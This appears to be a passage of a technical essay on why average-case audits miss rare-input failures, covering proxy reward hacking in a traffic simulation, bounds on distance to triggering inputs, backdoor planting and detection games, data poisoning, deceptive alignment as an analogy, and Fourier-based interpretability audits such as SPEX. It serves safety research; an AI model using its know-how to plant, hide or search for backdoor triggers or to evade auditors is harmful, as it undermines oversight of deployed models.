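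Training can lead a system to rare situations even without a hostile searcher. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied systems trained to maximize a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the situations that some ordinary base policy (a rule for choosing actions) visits. In a traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under a policy modeled on human drivers. Training on speed alone produced autonomous cars that blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited. The median true reward was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so that situation had almost no weight in the original correlation.

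Laidlaw and colleagues prove a transfer bound for this setting. Let r be the correlation under the base policy and χ² the divergence of the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

With a correlation of 0.99 and a χ² of 100, the proxy must improve by more than 1.41 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. At a χ² of 10,000, it must improve by more than 14. This suggests penalizing the χ² divergence during training. In the traffic simulation, the best penalty strength tested reduced the loss to about half the base policy's.

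To apply the penalty, they estimate the divergence with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate, but counts visits when the situations and actions are few and discrete. Such estimates are useful for steering training, but they come from samples, so a count leaves out any situation too rare to appear in them, even though that situation can contribute heavily to the true χ².

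### How close the nearest bad input is

An attacker may prefer to start from an ordinary input and alter it slightly. For uniform bits, even a rare set is close to almost every input. This follows from concentration of measure, the principle that a quantity depending on many independent variables, but only a little on each, is rarely far from its average.

Let D(x) be the number of bits one must flip to move x into A. Flipping one bit changes D by at most 1. For such functions, McDiarmid's inequality, in the form given in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), states that if D has average a over random inputs, then

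Pr[D(x) ≤ a − b] ≤ e^(−2b²/n)

for every b ≥ 0. Set b = a. The left side becomes the probability that D(x) is zero, which is the probability α that x is already in A. So α ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and solving for a gives

a ≤ √(n·ln(1/α)/2).

For 1,000 bits and α = 10^(−6), the average distance to A is at most about 83 flips, whereas two random inputs differ in 500 bits on average. Applying the same inequality to large values of D shows that at least 99% of inputs lie within 131 flips of A.

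The bound grows slowly as the event becomes rarer. For 1,000 bits, it rises from 83 flips at α = 10^(−6) to 118 at α = 10^(−12). For a million bits and α = 10^(−6), it is about 2,630 flips, or only 0.26% of the input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, reach almost the same bound from the fact that, among sets of a given size, balls grow most slowly when their neighbors are added. The 1,000-bit inputs with at least 576 ones form such a ball. A random input is about 76 flips away from it on average, so the bound of 83 is nearly as good as possible. Diochnos et al. also calculate that if a classifier has a 1% error rate on 1,000 uniform bits, half of all inputs must be within about 37 flips of an error.

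A bound on distance doesn't show how to find the flips. From a random 1,000-bit input, the 20-bit trigger is only 10 flips away on average, but there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 bits out of 1,000, and the model's output stays at 1 until all 20 trigger bits are right. An attacker does better to try uniformly random inputs, which hit the trigger after about a million tries on average. The attacker can then use 1,000 more queries to flip each bit of the successful input in turn and see which flips turn the behavior off. This identifies all 20 trigger bits, so the attacker can trigger the behavior from any input.

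Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) show in *Computational Concentration of Measure* that something similar works for every set A. Their algorithm can test whether any input it chooses lies in A. It goes through the bits of the starting input in order and decides whether to flip each one based on how much the flip would raise the chance of ending up in A. For nearly all starting inputs, it reaches A in time polynomial in n and 1/α, using at most a constant multiple of the number of flips guaranteed by concentration. They also prove that an efficient search must test inputs far from the starting point, and that methods that fix all their queries in advance need exponentially many queries.

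The dependence on 1/α matters because a million queries is feasible, but a model can contain triggers far rarer than one in a million. Hilton points to cryptographic hash functions, which are quick to compute and hard to invert. Suppose a model misbehaves when the hash of its input begins with 100 zeros. If the hash behaves like a random function, the trigger has probability 2^(−100). A 1,000-bit input is then on average at most about 186 bit flips away from one that triggers the misbehavior, but nobody knows a practical way to find those flips.

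The bound also doesn't guarantee that the altered input is natural. Flipping 83 bits may turn a sentence into gibberish that no user would type and a simple filter would reject. The argument depends on the bits being independent. Suppose all 1,000 bits are copies of one bit, which is −1 with probability one in a million. The rare input is then 1,000 flips away from the common one. Diochnos and colleagues say that results like theirs do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. For those inputs, the uniform calculation is a reason to look for nearby failures, but it doesn't show that they exist.

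### From frequency to harm

So far every failure has counted as equally harmful. Let h(x) be the harm the model does if it misbehaves at x. The expected harm per use is the sum of P(x)·h(x) over the inputs in A, which equals the failure probability times the average harm of a failure. Over N uses, the expected harm is N times as large.

The L2 error between two ±1-valued functions is four times the probability that they differ, regardless of how much each difference costs. Suppose one model makes a one-dollar mistake on 1% of inputs, and another makes a billion-dollar mistake on one input in a million. Compared with a model that is always right, the first has an L2 error of 0.04 and the second has an error of 0.000004, which is 10,000 times smaller. But the second model's mistakes cost an average of $1,000 per use, while the first's cost one cent.

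An auditor could weight the squared error by severity. This is another change of distribution, which multiplies each probability P(x) by the severity h(x) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The largest density ratio is the greatest severity divided by the average severity. If one input in a billion could lead to a billion-dollar loss and every other input to a one-dollar loss, the average is about two dollars and the ratio is about 500 million, so an unweighted error of one in a million gives no useful bound on the weighted error.

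If no failure can cost more than M, the pieces fit together. With N uses, a density ratio of at most B and an L2 error of ε, the expected harm is at most

N · M · B · ε.

If a program sorts one company's invoices and each mistake costs at most $100 to fix, then with B = 2 and ε = 10^(−6), the expected loss over ten million invoices is at most $2,000. For practical purposes, the spectral tail is harmless here, whatever it contains. That conclusion depends on bounded harm, stable inputs, and nobody searching for the failures, since a fraudulent supplier who found one could submit it every day.

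Retraining can make stable inputs less necessary. In *low stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if only average behavior over long periods matters and no small number of decisions matters much. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but its developers can train it on the new inputs before the damage adds up. Christiano's formal condition is that the most damage one decision can do, times the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, must be small compared with everything at stake. The mathematical guarantee covers only convex training problems, and training a neural network is not one, though Christiano expects something similar to hold. He also concedes that a low-stakes world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that no human understands.

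Buhl and colleagues build on this definition. Their research agent works in an isolated data center that its developers reset after each run, and they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They argue that sabotaging a research project would take some number Z of bad actions, more than the agent could perform in one run.

The average error rate does not determine how errors cluster. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is one in 10,000, and sabotage takes ten errors. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But a model that makes ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others has the same error rate, and it makes enough errors for sabotage in 10% of runs. Buhl and colleagues list coordination between runs as a way their argument could fail, and they limit their sketch to settings where a few errors cannot do great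 harm.

### The comparison with engineering

One could object that this is too demanding, since ordinary engineering doesn't prove the absence of every dangerous failure either. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of programmable electronic systems, calls for measuring risk and reducing it until it is acceptable. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, contrasts this with the earlier ideal of finding and fixing everything that could go dangerously wrong, which people had come to regard as an endless task. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a standard definition of a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment," and define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Average-case evidence fits naturally into a safety case.

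The reply is good for the invoice sorter. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that anyone can use, because the conditions are much harder to meet when the operating environment includes whatever users type and some users are looking for failures. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally treated safety cases and security cases as separate fields, so the success of safety cases is limited evidence about systems under attack.

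They also object to inferring safety mainly from tests of a finished system. In their comparison, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with tests as one step among many. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the level life-critical software needs. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that the levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest." An L2 bound estimated from samples has the same limit. A bound derived from a theorem about the model's structure would not,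 but it would still only bound an average over a stated distribution.

The hardest case is harm with no upper limit. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a deployment has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity term in a conventional risk assessment appears to be infinite. In the formula above, an infinite M makes the bound infinite for every positive ε. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the person responsible may stop once the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. That principle can justify a decision to deploy, but it doesn't give a value for M.

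## How behavior on rare inputs arises in trained models

A trained model can behave strangely on a rare input because its training data contained no such input, so the training procedure alone determined the output. Someone may also have planted the behavior.

### Gaps in the training data

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the examples. If a rare event never occurs in the examples, they do not determine what the network does when that event happens.

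*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the extreme case, in which training covers one part of the cube {−1,1}^n completely and leaves out the rest. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are never both −1 in the data. Then at least one of them is 1 in every example, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, which expands to x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | In the training data | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
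|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −3 |

The formulas x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁x₂ both fit the data perfectly, but they have opposite signs on the missing case. Any mixture (1 − a)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + a·x₁x₂, where a is the leakage, also fits the data perfectly. Its value on the missing case is −3 + 4a, so a network that learns such a mixture gets the sign right there only if a is above ¾.

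An interpolator is a function that matches the target on every training input. Interpolators can be ranked by their degree profiles. A function's degree profile lists its Fourier weight at each degree, from highest to lowest, under the uniform distribution on the whole cube. One profile is smaller than another if it has less weight at the first degree where they differ. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the smallest profile. It is unique because the average of two different interpolators with equal profiles would be an interpolator with a smaller profile. In the example, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, even though its total weight is 3 and that of x₁x₂ is 1.

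When exactly one pattern of the n relevant bits is missing, every interpolator equals the target plus some multiple of that pattern's indicator, whose degree-n coefficient is ±2^(−n). The minimum-degree interpolator uses the multiple that cancels the target's degree-n term, so its error on that pattern is 2^n times the absolute value of that term's coefficient. For x₁x₂ the error is 4, since the target is 1 on the missing pattern and the interpolator is −3.

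For the 20-bit trigger function, the top coefficient has size 2^(−19), so the error is 2 and the output at the trigger changes from −1 to 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1. If −1 is a harmful output, a bias toward low degree helps, because the learned function will not output −1 at the trigger. But suppose the 20 bits are alarms in a chemical plant and −1 means "shut down". If the plant's records contain every combination of alarms except all 20 at once, a controller that learns the minimum-degree interpolator never shuts the plant down.

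In these examples, the spectral tail does not cause the behavior on rare inputs. A model that has learned x₁ + x₂ − 1 has degree 1, and a list of its terms under the uniform distribution describes it correctly at every input, so an auditor can substitute (−1, −1) and get −3. The two formulas agree on the training data, so averages over that data cannot show which one the model has learned.

### Which networks learn the low-degree solution

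Abbe and colleagues proved that the random features model learns the minimum-degree interpolator in a certain limit. This model is a network with one layer of random, fixed units, and training adjusts only the output weights. With d input bits, the squared coefficient of any particular product of k bits in a typical unit is of order d^(−k). To produce that product with coefficient 1, the squares of the output weights must add up to about d^k. Gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, so it favors products of fewer bits.

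Ignoring constant factors, the penalty is d² for x₁x₂ and 2d + 1 for x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is 225 against 31 for 15 bits. The mixture with the lowest penalty then has a leakage of about 12% at 15 bits and 2% at 100. The theorem requires the number of relevant bits to stay fixed as d grows, and it requires units that respond to products of every low degree. The common ReLU unit only partly meets the second requirement, so in a random features model with ReLU units, a product of three bits need not have a lower penalty than a product of four. A version of the theorem has also been proved for some linear networks, where the only choice is between a constant and a bit that never changed during training.

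For Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the evidence comes from experiments. Abbe and colleagues trained small Transformers on 15-bit inputs with three target functions, ten times each, and all the results were close to the minimum-degree interpolator. One target arranged the bits in a circle and summed the 15 products of three adjacent bits. The first three bits were never all −1 in training. On these missing inputs, which make up one-eighth of the cube, the minimum-degree interpolator is too high by 8, so its average squared error over the whole cube is 8. The trained networks had an error of 8.14. Penalizing them for changing their output when the bits were reordered cut the error to 0.95, but this requires knowing that the target has that symmetry.

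Other networks learned mixtures of the lower- and higher-degree solutions. An ordinary network with four hidden layers kept part of the higher-degree term, and large learning rates (bigger adjustments at each training step) could increase that part. The bias toward the lower-degree solution also depends on the input containing some irrelevant bits. When the input contained only four bits, one of them constant in training, a Transformer almost recovered their product. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the lower-degree solution.

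In these Transformers, every position can draw on every other. Language models that generate text usually have causal attention, where each position draws only on earlier ones. With causal attention and no other information about position, the leakage for a product of two bits was about one half in two of the eight arrangements tested and at most 0.15 in the rest. With position information added, it was at most 0.17 in all eight.

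Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, asked what happens when inputs can take more than two values. They proved that random features models still learn a solution of minimum degree if the random weights are very small, or if the inputs are roots of unity, evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With ordinary numbers the rule can fail. They trained a Transformer to multiply x₁ and x₂, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, on data in which at least one of the two was always 1. The linear formula x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits such data too, but the network settled close to

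½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On all nine possible inputs, this polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The network had found a simple rule, but one that does not count as simple when simplicity means low degree. It is still wrong at (−1, −1), where it gives −1.

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated several of the tests on ±1 inputs. On the two-bit product, standard Transformers got every seen input right and every unseen input wrong in all five runs. Their average squared error was 1.41, compared with 4 for the exact minimum-degree interpolator. If nearly all of that error came from the unseen quarter of the cube, the typical output there was about −1.4, which corresponds to a leakage of about 0.4. The low-degree formula therefore predicted the sign of the Transformers' wrong outputs but overestimated their size.

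They then used an attention mask to give the network a strong initial preference for combining the two relevant bits. Accuracy on the unseen inputs rose to 100%, but weaker versions of the mask left it at 0%. They acknowledge that the method assumes the designer knows which inputs should interact, which is much less clear for language than for logic puzzles.

A network can also get withheld cases right without such a mask. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a small Transformer learned a rule based on XOR, the yes/no version of the product, with some patterns withheld from training. A second classifier read the correct answers for those patterns from the network's internal activity with 94–100% accuracy. Training covered four consecutive steps of a process, and errors at later steps corrected earlier ones, which may have given the network indirect evidence about the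 withheld patterns.

The preference for simple functions can be described in terms of sensitivity as well as degree. A function has low sensitivity if its output seldom changes when one input bit flips. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that Transformers with random weights favor such functions, and reports that the preference persists after training. This preference would not exclude a rare trigger, because on a random input the average number of single-bit flips that change the output of the 20-bit trigger function is only 40/2^20, or about 0.00004. The preference can be harmful when the correct output is sensitive to small changes in the input. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that it makes Transformers less able to learn some Boolean functions when the input features are noisy.

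### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs that meet a trigger. The attacker need not rely on gaps in the data or on any preference of the training procedure. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can notice the backdoor at the moment a triggering input arrives. They define a game:

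1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and an ordinary yes/no function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description, can try it on random inputs, and must decide which case it is.

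Guessing wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already has an exception at x* and plant the backdoor by moving the exception elsewhere. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would then see a function with one exception at a random place, together with an unrelated input.

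The performance of a defender with unlimited computing power depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every possible yes/no labeling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For rules that label every number above some cutoff "yes", it is 1, because no such rule labels the lower of two numbers "yes" and the higher "no". For yes/no functions that round a polynomial score of degree at most 3 in 100 binary features, it is 166,751, the number of coefficients in the polynomial.

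Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is 1 minus a quantity proportional to VC dimension times ε, or ½ if that is larger. Their defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, then uses a learning algorithm to predict from the outputs what the function should return on the input being checked. Even if the function has a backdoor, there is at least an 80% chance that a sample of about 1/(5ε) random inputs includes no altered ones. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

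The proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at roughly 15 times the VC dimension times ε. For the degree-3 scores, the bound is 0.25% when ε is one in a billion, but at one in a million it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Rarity therefore helps this defender, who waits for the trigger to arrive and can collect more clean answers for comparison when fewer inputs are altered. However, it defeats an auditor who looks for the trigger by random testing.

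The general method takes exponential time, but a faster one exists if the class is efficiently PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples, whatever the input distribution. Every such class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. The degree-3 scores are efficiently PAC-learnable because linear programming can fit them to examples. Some contrived classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though Christiano and colleagues know of no natural ones.

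When inputs to a decision tree are uniform, the defender can count how many questions the tree asks before it answers and flag the input if there are too many. Suppose trees f and f* give different answers on the trigger, f after k steps and f* after k* steps. Any input that agrees with the trigger on all the bits tested along both paths gets the same two answers, so the trees disagree on at least a 2^(−(k+k*)) fraction of inputs. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε = 10^(−12) of inputs, k + k* must be at least 40.

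Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender raises the alarm at 20 steps or more. A random input takes that many steps in f with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%, so false alarms are rare. The defender misses the backdoor only if f* takes fewer than 20 steps on the trigger. In that case f must take at least 21 steps on the same trigger, which has probability below 0.05% because the trigger is drawn at random. The check runs the tree only once, which takes far less computation than learning the tree.

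The depth check inspects how the model computes this one answer, which an average over inputs cannot do. The check does not carry over easily to other models. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. At every gate in the formula, each possible combination of incoming signals occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a defender who looked at one gate at a time would see nothing unusual on the trigger input.

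For general circuits of polynomial size, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the attacker changes the circuit's output on only one input. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, and that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

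A defender who must judge the model without being shown a triggering input faces a harder task still. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that some planted backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended undetectability to a class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power and access to every weight barely help. (Removing a backdoor without detecting it is a separate problem, and sometimes an easier one.)

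### What the training data can reveal

An auditor who has the training data can find gaps in it. With 1,000 yes/no features, the auditor can check all two million or so combinations of two feature values and list those that never occur. If the network is known to favor low-degree solutions, the auditor can compute the minimum-degree interpolator, predict the output on a missing combination, and then construct such an input to test the prediction. Larger combinations are harder to check because there are so many gaps. Any 20 features have 1,048,576 combinations, so a million examples must miss at least 48,576 of them. There are also about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 features from 1,000, so the auditor needs some idea of which features matter.

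A backdoor may also leave traces in the data if the attacker planted it by poisoning, which means adding training examples that teach the model to respond to the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a training procedure that installs a trigger condition from labeled examples has learned that condition. A defender with as many representative examples, labeled as triggering or not, can recover the condition by running the same procedure. Kaneko's theorem covers poisoning in which the condition reaches the model only through the labels.

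Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and half of all lists met the secret trigger condition. When the condition depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When it depended on all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance level. The attacker's models had partly memorized their training examples, but the backdoor did not work on new inputs.

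Rare triggers are difficult for the defender, who needs examples of them. In another experiment, the trigger was several particular strings appearing together. A defender without known examples used a search method to propose likely triggers and labeled them by the model's response. This worked for combinations of up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten within the limit of 10,000 examples.

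If an attacker writes a backdoor directly into the weights, the training data may contain no trace of it. Two models trained on the same data can then differ only at the trigger, so the behavior can't be predicted from the data alone. The same holds for some backdoors planted through the random numbers used in training. Kaneko notes that every known backdoor with cryptographic protection uses a channel other than the labels.

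Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Their guarantees about backdoors do not carry over, because nobody plants the deceptive behavior and no rule makes its trigger random. They are especially doubtful of defenses that relearn the model, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. But they suggest that the developers' access to the whole training history, including the data, might be enough to detect the trigger even when the finished network is too complicated to understand.

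## What has been measured in neural networks

When experimenters choose the function a network is trained on, they know that function's Fourier expansion in advance. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, so researchers have to estimate the expansion from the model's outputs. Since 2025 several groups have done this, and they report that a small number of terms can reproduce much of a model's behavior. Most of their scores are averages, though, and the few tests that search for the worst inputs give less favorable results.

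### One prompt and its masks

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) turns a language model into a function of yes/no variables by fixing one prompt and masking parts of it. Each variable records whether one word is kept or replaced with a placeholder, so a prompt of n words has 2^n masked versions. The value function f assigns a number to each version. For a model that classifies film reviews, f is the score the model gives to "positive". For a model that writes answers, f measures how probable the model's original answer is given the masked prompt. The variables can also stand for whole sentences or patches of an image.

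The Fourier expansion of f then describes how the words affect f, both individually and in combination. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are complimentary only together, which a method that scores each word separately misses.

A 100-word prompt has about 79 million combinations of up to five words, too many to estimate one by one. SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) relies on only a few of them having large coefficients, and it chooses its masks to find those few:

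1. It gives every word a random 8-bit label. The labels define 256 masks on which many different parities coincide, so a Fourier transform of the 256 outputs yields 256 sums, and each coefficient of f contributes to exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.
2. To identify the words behind a large sum, it queries the same 256 masks again with a chosen set of words switched from kept to masked or back. A coefficient changes sign if the switched set contains an odd number of its words. After about 5·log₂ n such sets, the pattern of signs identifies the combination. The sets come from an error-correcting code, so the decoder can tolerate some signs that smaller coefficients have corrupted.
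3. It subtracts each decoded term from the other sums it contributes to, which can expose further terms, and repeats.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of labels, which takes 31,488 queries for a prompt of 93 to 215 words. The decoder's settings suit combinations of up to about five words. SPEX produces a surrogate formula f̂ with 36 to 370 terms on average, depending on the task and prompt length.

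The score for a surrogate is

R² = 1 − (average of (f̂ − f)²) / (average of (f − f̄)²),

where f̄ is the average of f. The numerator is the L2 error, and the denominator is the total weight of the nonconstant terms. An R² of 0.87 therefore means that the surrogate leaves 13% of the variation in f unexplained. Kang and colleagues estimate the score on 10,000 random masks per prompt, each of which keeps any given word with probability ½.

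The tests used 160 film reviews for DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify them, and 200 reading questions for a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The questions came from HotpotQA, where the variables were sentences, and DROP, where they were words. The last column below gives the result for the better of two methods that score each word or sentence separately.

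| Task and prompt length | Average number of terms | R² of SPEX | R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

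The perfect score for the shortest reviews is weak evidence of concentration, because an 11-word review has only 2,048 masks and SPEX's budget allows more queries than that. On the longer prompts, which are a better test, fewer than 120 terms explain between half and nearly nine-tenths of the variation, and including interactions clearly helps. The unexplained 13% to 50% is far above the 0.1% that an optimistic auditor might assume, so these models show moderate concentration on short lists of terms.

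### Interactions that come with their subsets

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reach similar scores with about a tenth of the queries. They mask the prompt at random, record the model's outputs, and fit gradient-boosted trees to them, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. The trees serve as a proxy for the model, and their Fourier expansion is easy to compute exactly. If a tree tests word i first, its expansion is half the sum of its two branches' expansions, plus xᵢ times half their difference (the xᵢ = 1 branch minus the other). They apply this rule from the leaves up and add the expansions of all the trees. They then keep only the largest coefficients. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, and on pairs of images and captions from MS-COCO, about 200 coefficients did as well as the full list.

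Trees suit this job because when a combination of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it usually do too. To measure this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from each of the two tasks until R² exceeded 0.9, and took the k largest terms. For each term, they calculated what share of the combinations obtained by dropping one word were also among the k largest. The average share was above 80% for every k they tried.

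Even so, an auditor may not be able to detect a dangerous high-order interaction from its lower-order parts. The 20-bit trigger has all of its lower-order parts, but their coefficients are too small for any of them to appear in a list of the largest terms. The finding is also based on surrogates that may have missed up to 10% of the variation.

Trees can fail completely when the regularity is absent. A tree chooses its splits one variable at a time, and no single split reduces the error on a pure product of five variables. Butler and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial function made of ten random five-variable products.

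Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads, the components with which a Transformer moves information between positions in a text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Taking three consecutive layers at a time, they switched off random subsets of the 96 heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They fitted a surrogate to the results from 5,000 of the roughly 8 × 10^28 possible subsets and used it to choose which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those chosen by a linear fit or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. In the deeper layers, interactions accounted for more of the surrogate's weight, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

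That value function is already an average over the 120 questions before the Fourier expansion. A subset of heads that matters for only one question changes the accuracy by less than one percentage point, so behavior on a rare question has little effect on the data.

### Evidence from more models

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, chose ten meaningful words in each prompt, left the rest of the text unchanged, and ran the model on all 1,024 ways of masking those words instead of a sample. They tested more than a dozen open models, from BERT to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, on 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. Their formulas for the model's next-word score use AND terms, which are active when all the words in a set are present, and OR terms, which are active when at least one is. Typically, 50 to 150 of the roughly 2,000 possible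 terms per prompt had a noticeable effect on the score.

The check covers every mask, including the full prompt, so the formula cannot fail on an untested point of the cube. Checking every mask limits the test to ten words.

AND terms are also attractive to an auditor because the 20-bit trigger is a single AND term but spreads over a million Fourier coefficients. However, converting estimated Fourier coefficients to AND terms with the formula that Kang and colleagues give multiplies the coefficients for a set of 20 words, and any errors in the estimates, by 2^20. They chose the Fourier expansion partly because it does not amplify noise in this way.

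A theorem by Qihan Ren and co-workers, which Lou and colleagues cite, gives three conditions under which few interactions are large. The network must not use interactions of very high order. Its average response must rise as more words are revealed. The average response must also not fall too sharply when words are hidden, meaning that with m′ words revealed it must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average response with m revealed, for some fixed p. A model that reacts only when all 20 words of a prompt are present violates this last condition for every p, since its response is zero until the last word appears. The theorem therefore explains sparsity in models without such triggers, but an auditor cannot use it to show that a model has no trigger.

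Lou and colleagues also compared models in pairs. The interactions shared by two models were few (between 2 and 22 on average), strong, and mostly of low order. Those found in only one model numbered 58 to 78, involved more words, and largely canceled out, so Lou and colleagues compared them to noise. That comparison is reasonable for the full prompt, where every term is active and the canceling occurs. When part of the prompt is masked, only some of the terms are active, and these need not cancel. One would also expect to find a planted trigger among the high-order terms specific to one model.

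### The full prompt is a rare input

Uniform masking gives each of the 2^n versions of an n-word prompt the same probability. The prompt the user typed is one of these versions, so its probability is 2^(−n), which is one in 1,024 for ten words and about 8 × 10^(−31) for 100 words.

Versions close to the full prompt are also rare. A random mask keeps about half of the words, and the chance that it keeps at least 90 out of 100 is about 1.5 × 10^(−17). In practice, none of the 10,000 test masks for a 100-word prompt keeps that many. R² therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on text with about half of its words removed, which users rarely write.

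Suppose a surrogate matches a model perfectly, except that it misses a drop of ten standard deviations in the model's output when 20 particular words of the prompt are all present. The true R² is then about 0.9999, and there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 test masks keeps all 20 words, which would give a measured R² of exactly 1. The full prompt, which is the input people care about, contains all 20 words, so the surrogate is wrong there by ten standard deviations.

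The SPEX results show the opposite mismatch, in which a formula can be right at the full prompt but useless on average. SHAP, a popular method that gives each word a score, is designed so that the scores add up to the model's output on the unmasked prompt. Under uniform masks its R² was often negative, and for the longest reviews it averaged −17.31, so its squared error was about 18 times the variance of the model's outputs. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because SHAP was never meant to predict the outputs on random masks.

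In the studies of heads and training data, the random samples also leave out the full set. People use the model with all its heads, while a random subset keeps about half of them. Butler and colleagues also analyzed data from 300,000 image classifiers, with one variable for the presence of each of 50,000 pictures. Each classifier was trained on a random half of the pictures, so the sample never includes one trained on all of them.

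An auditor can keep each word with a probability other than ½. If each word of a 100-word prompt is kept with probability 0.99, the full prompt appears in 37% of samples, and the Fourier expansion for unbalanced variables still applies. A high score would then reflect behavior on light edits to the prompt, but the blind spot would shift to heavier edits, about which the score would provide little information.

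An even simpler check is to compare f̂ with f on the full prompt, which takes a single query. In the example above, this comparison would reveal the missing 20-word term. But it helps only with prompts the auditor already has. Each surrogate describes only the masked versions of one prompt, so it has no variable for a trigger phrase that the prompt does not contain, and masking cannot add the phrase.

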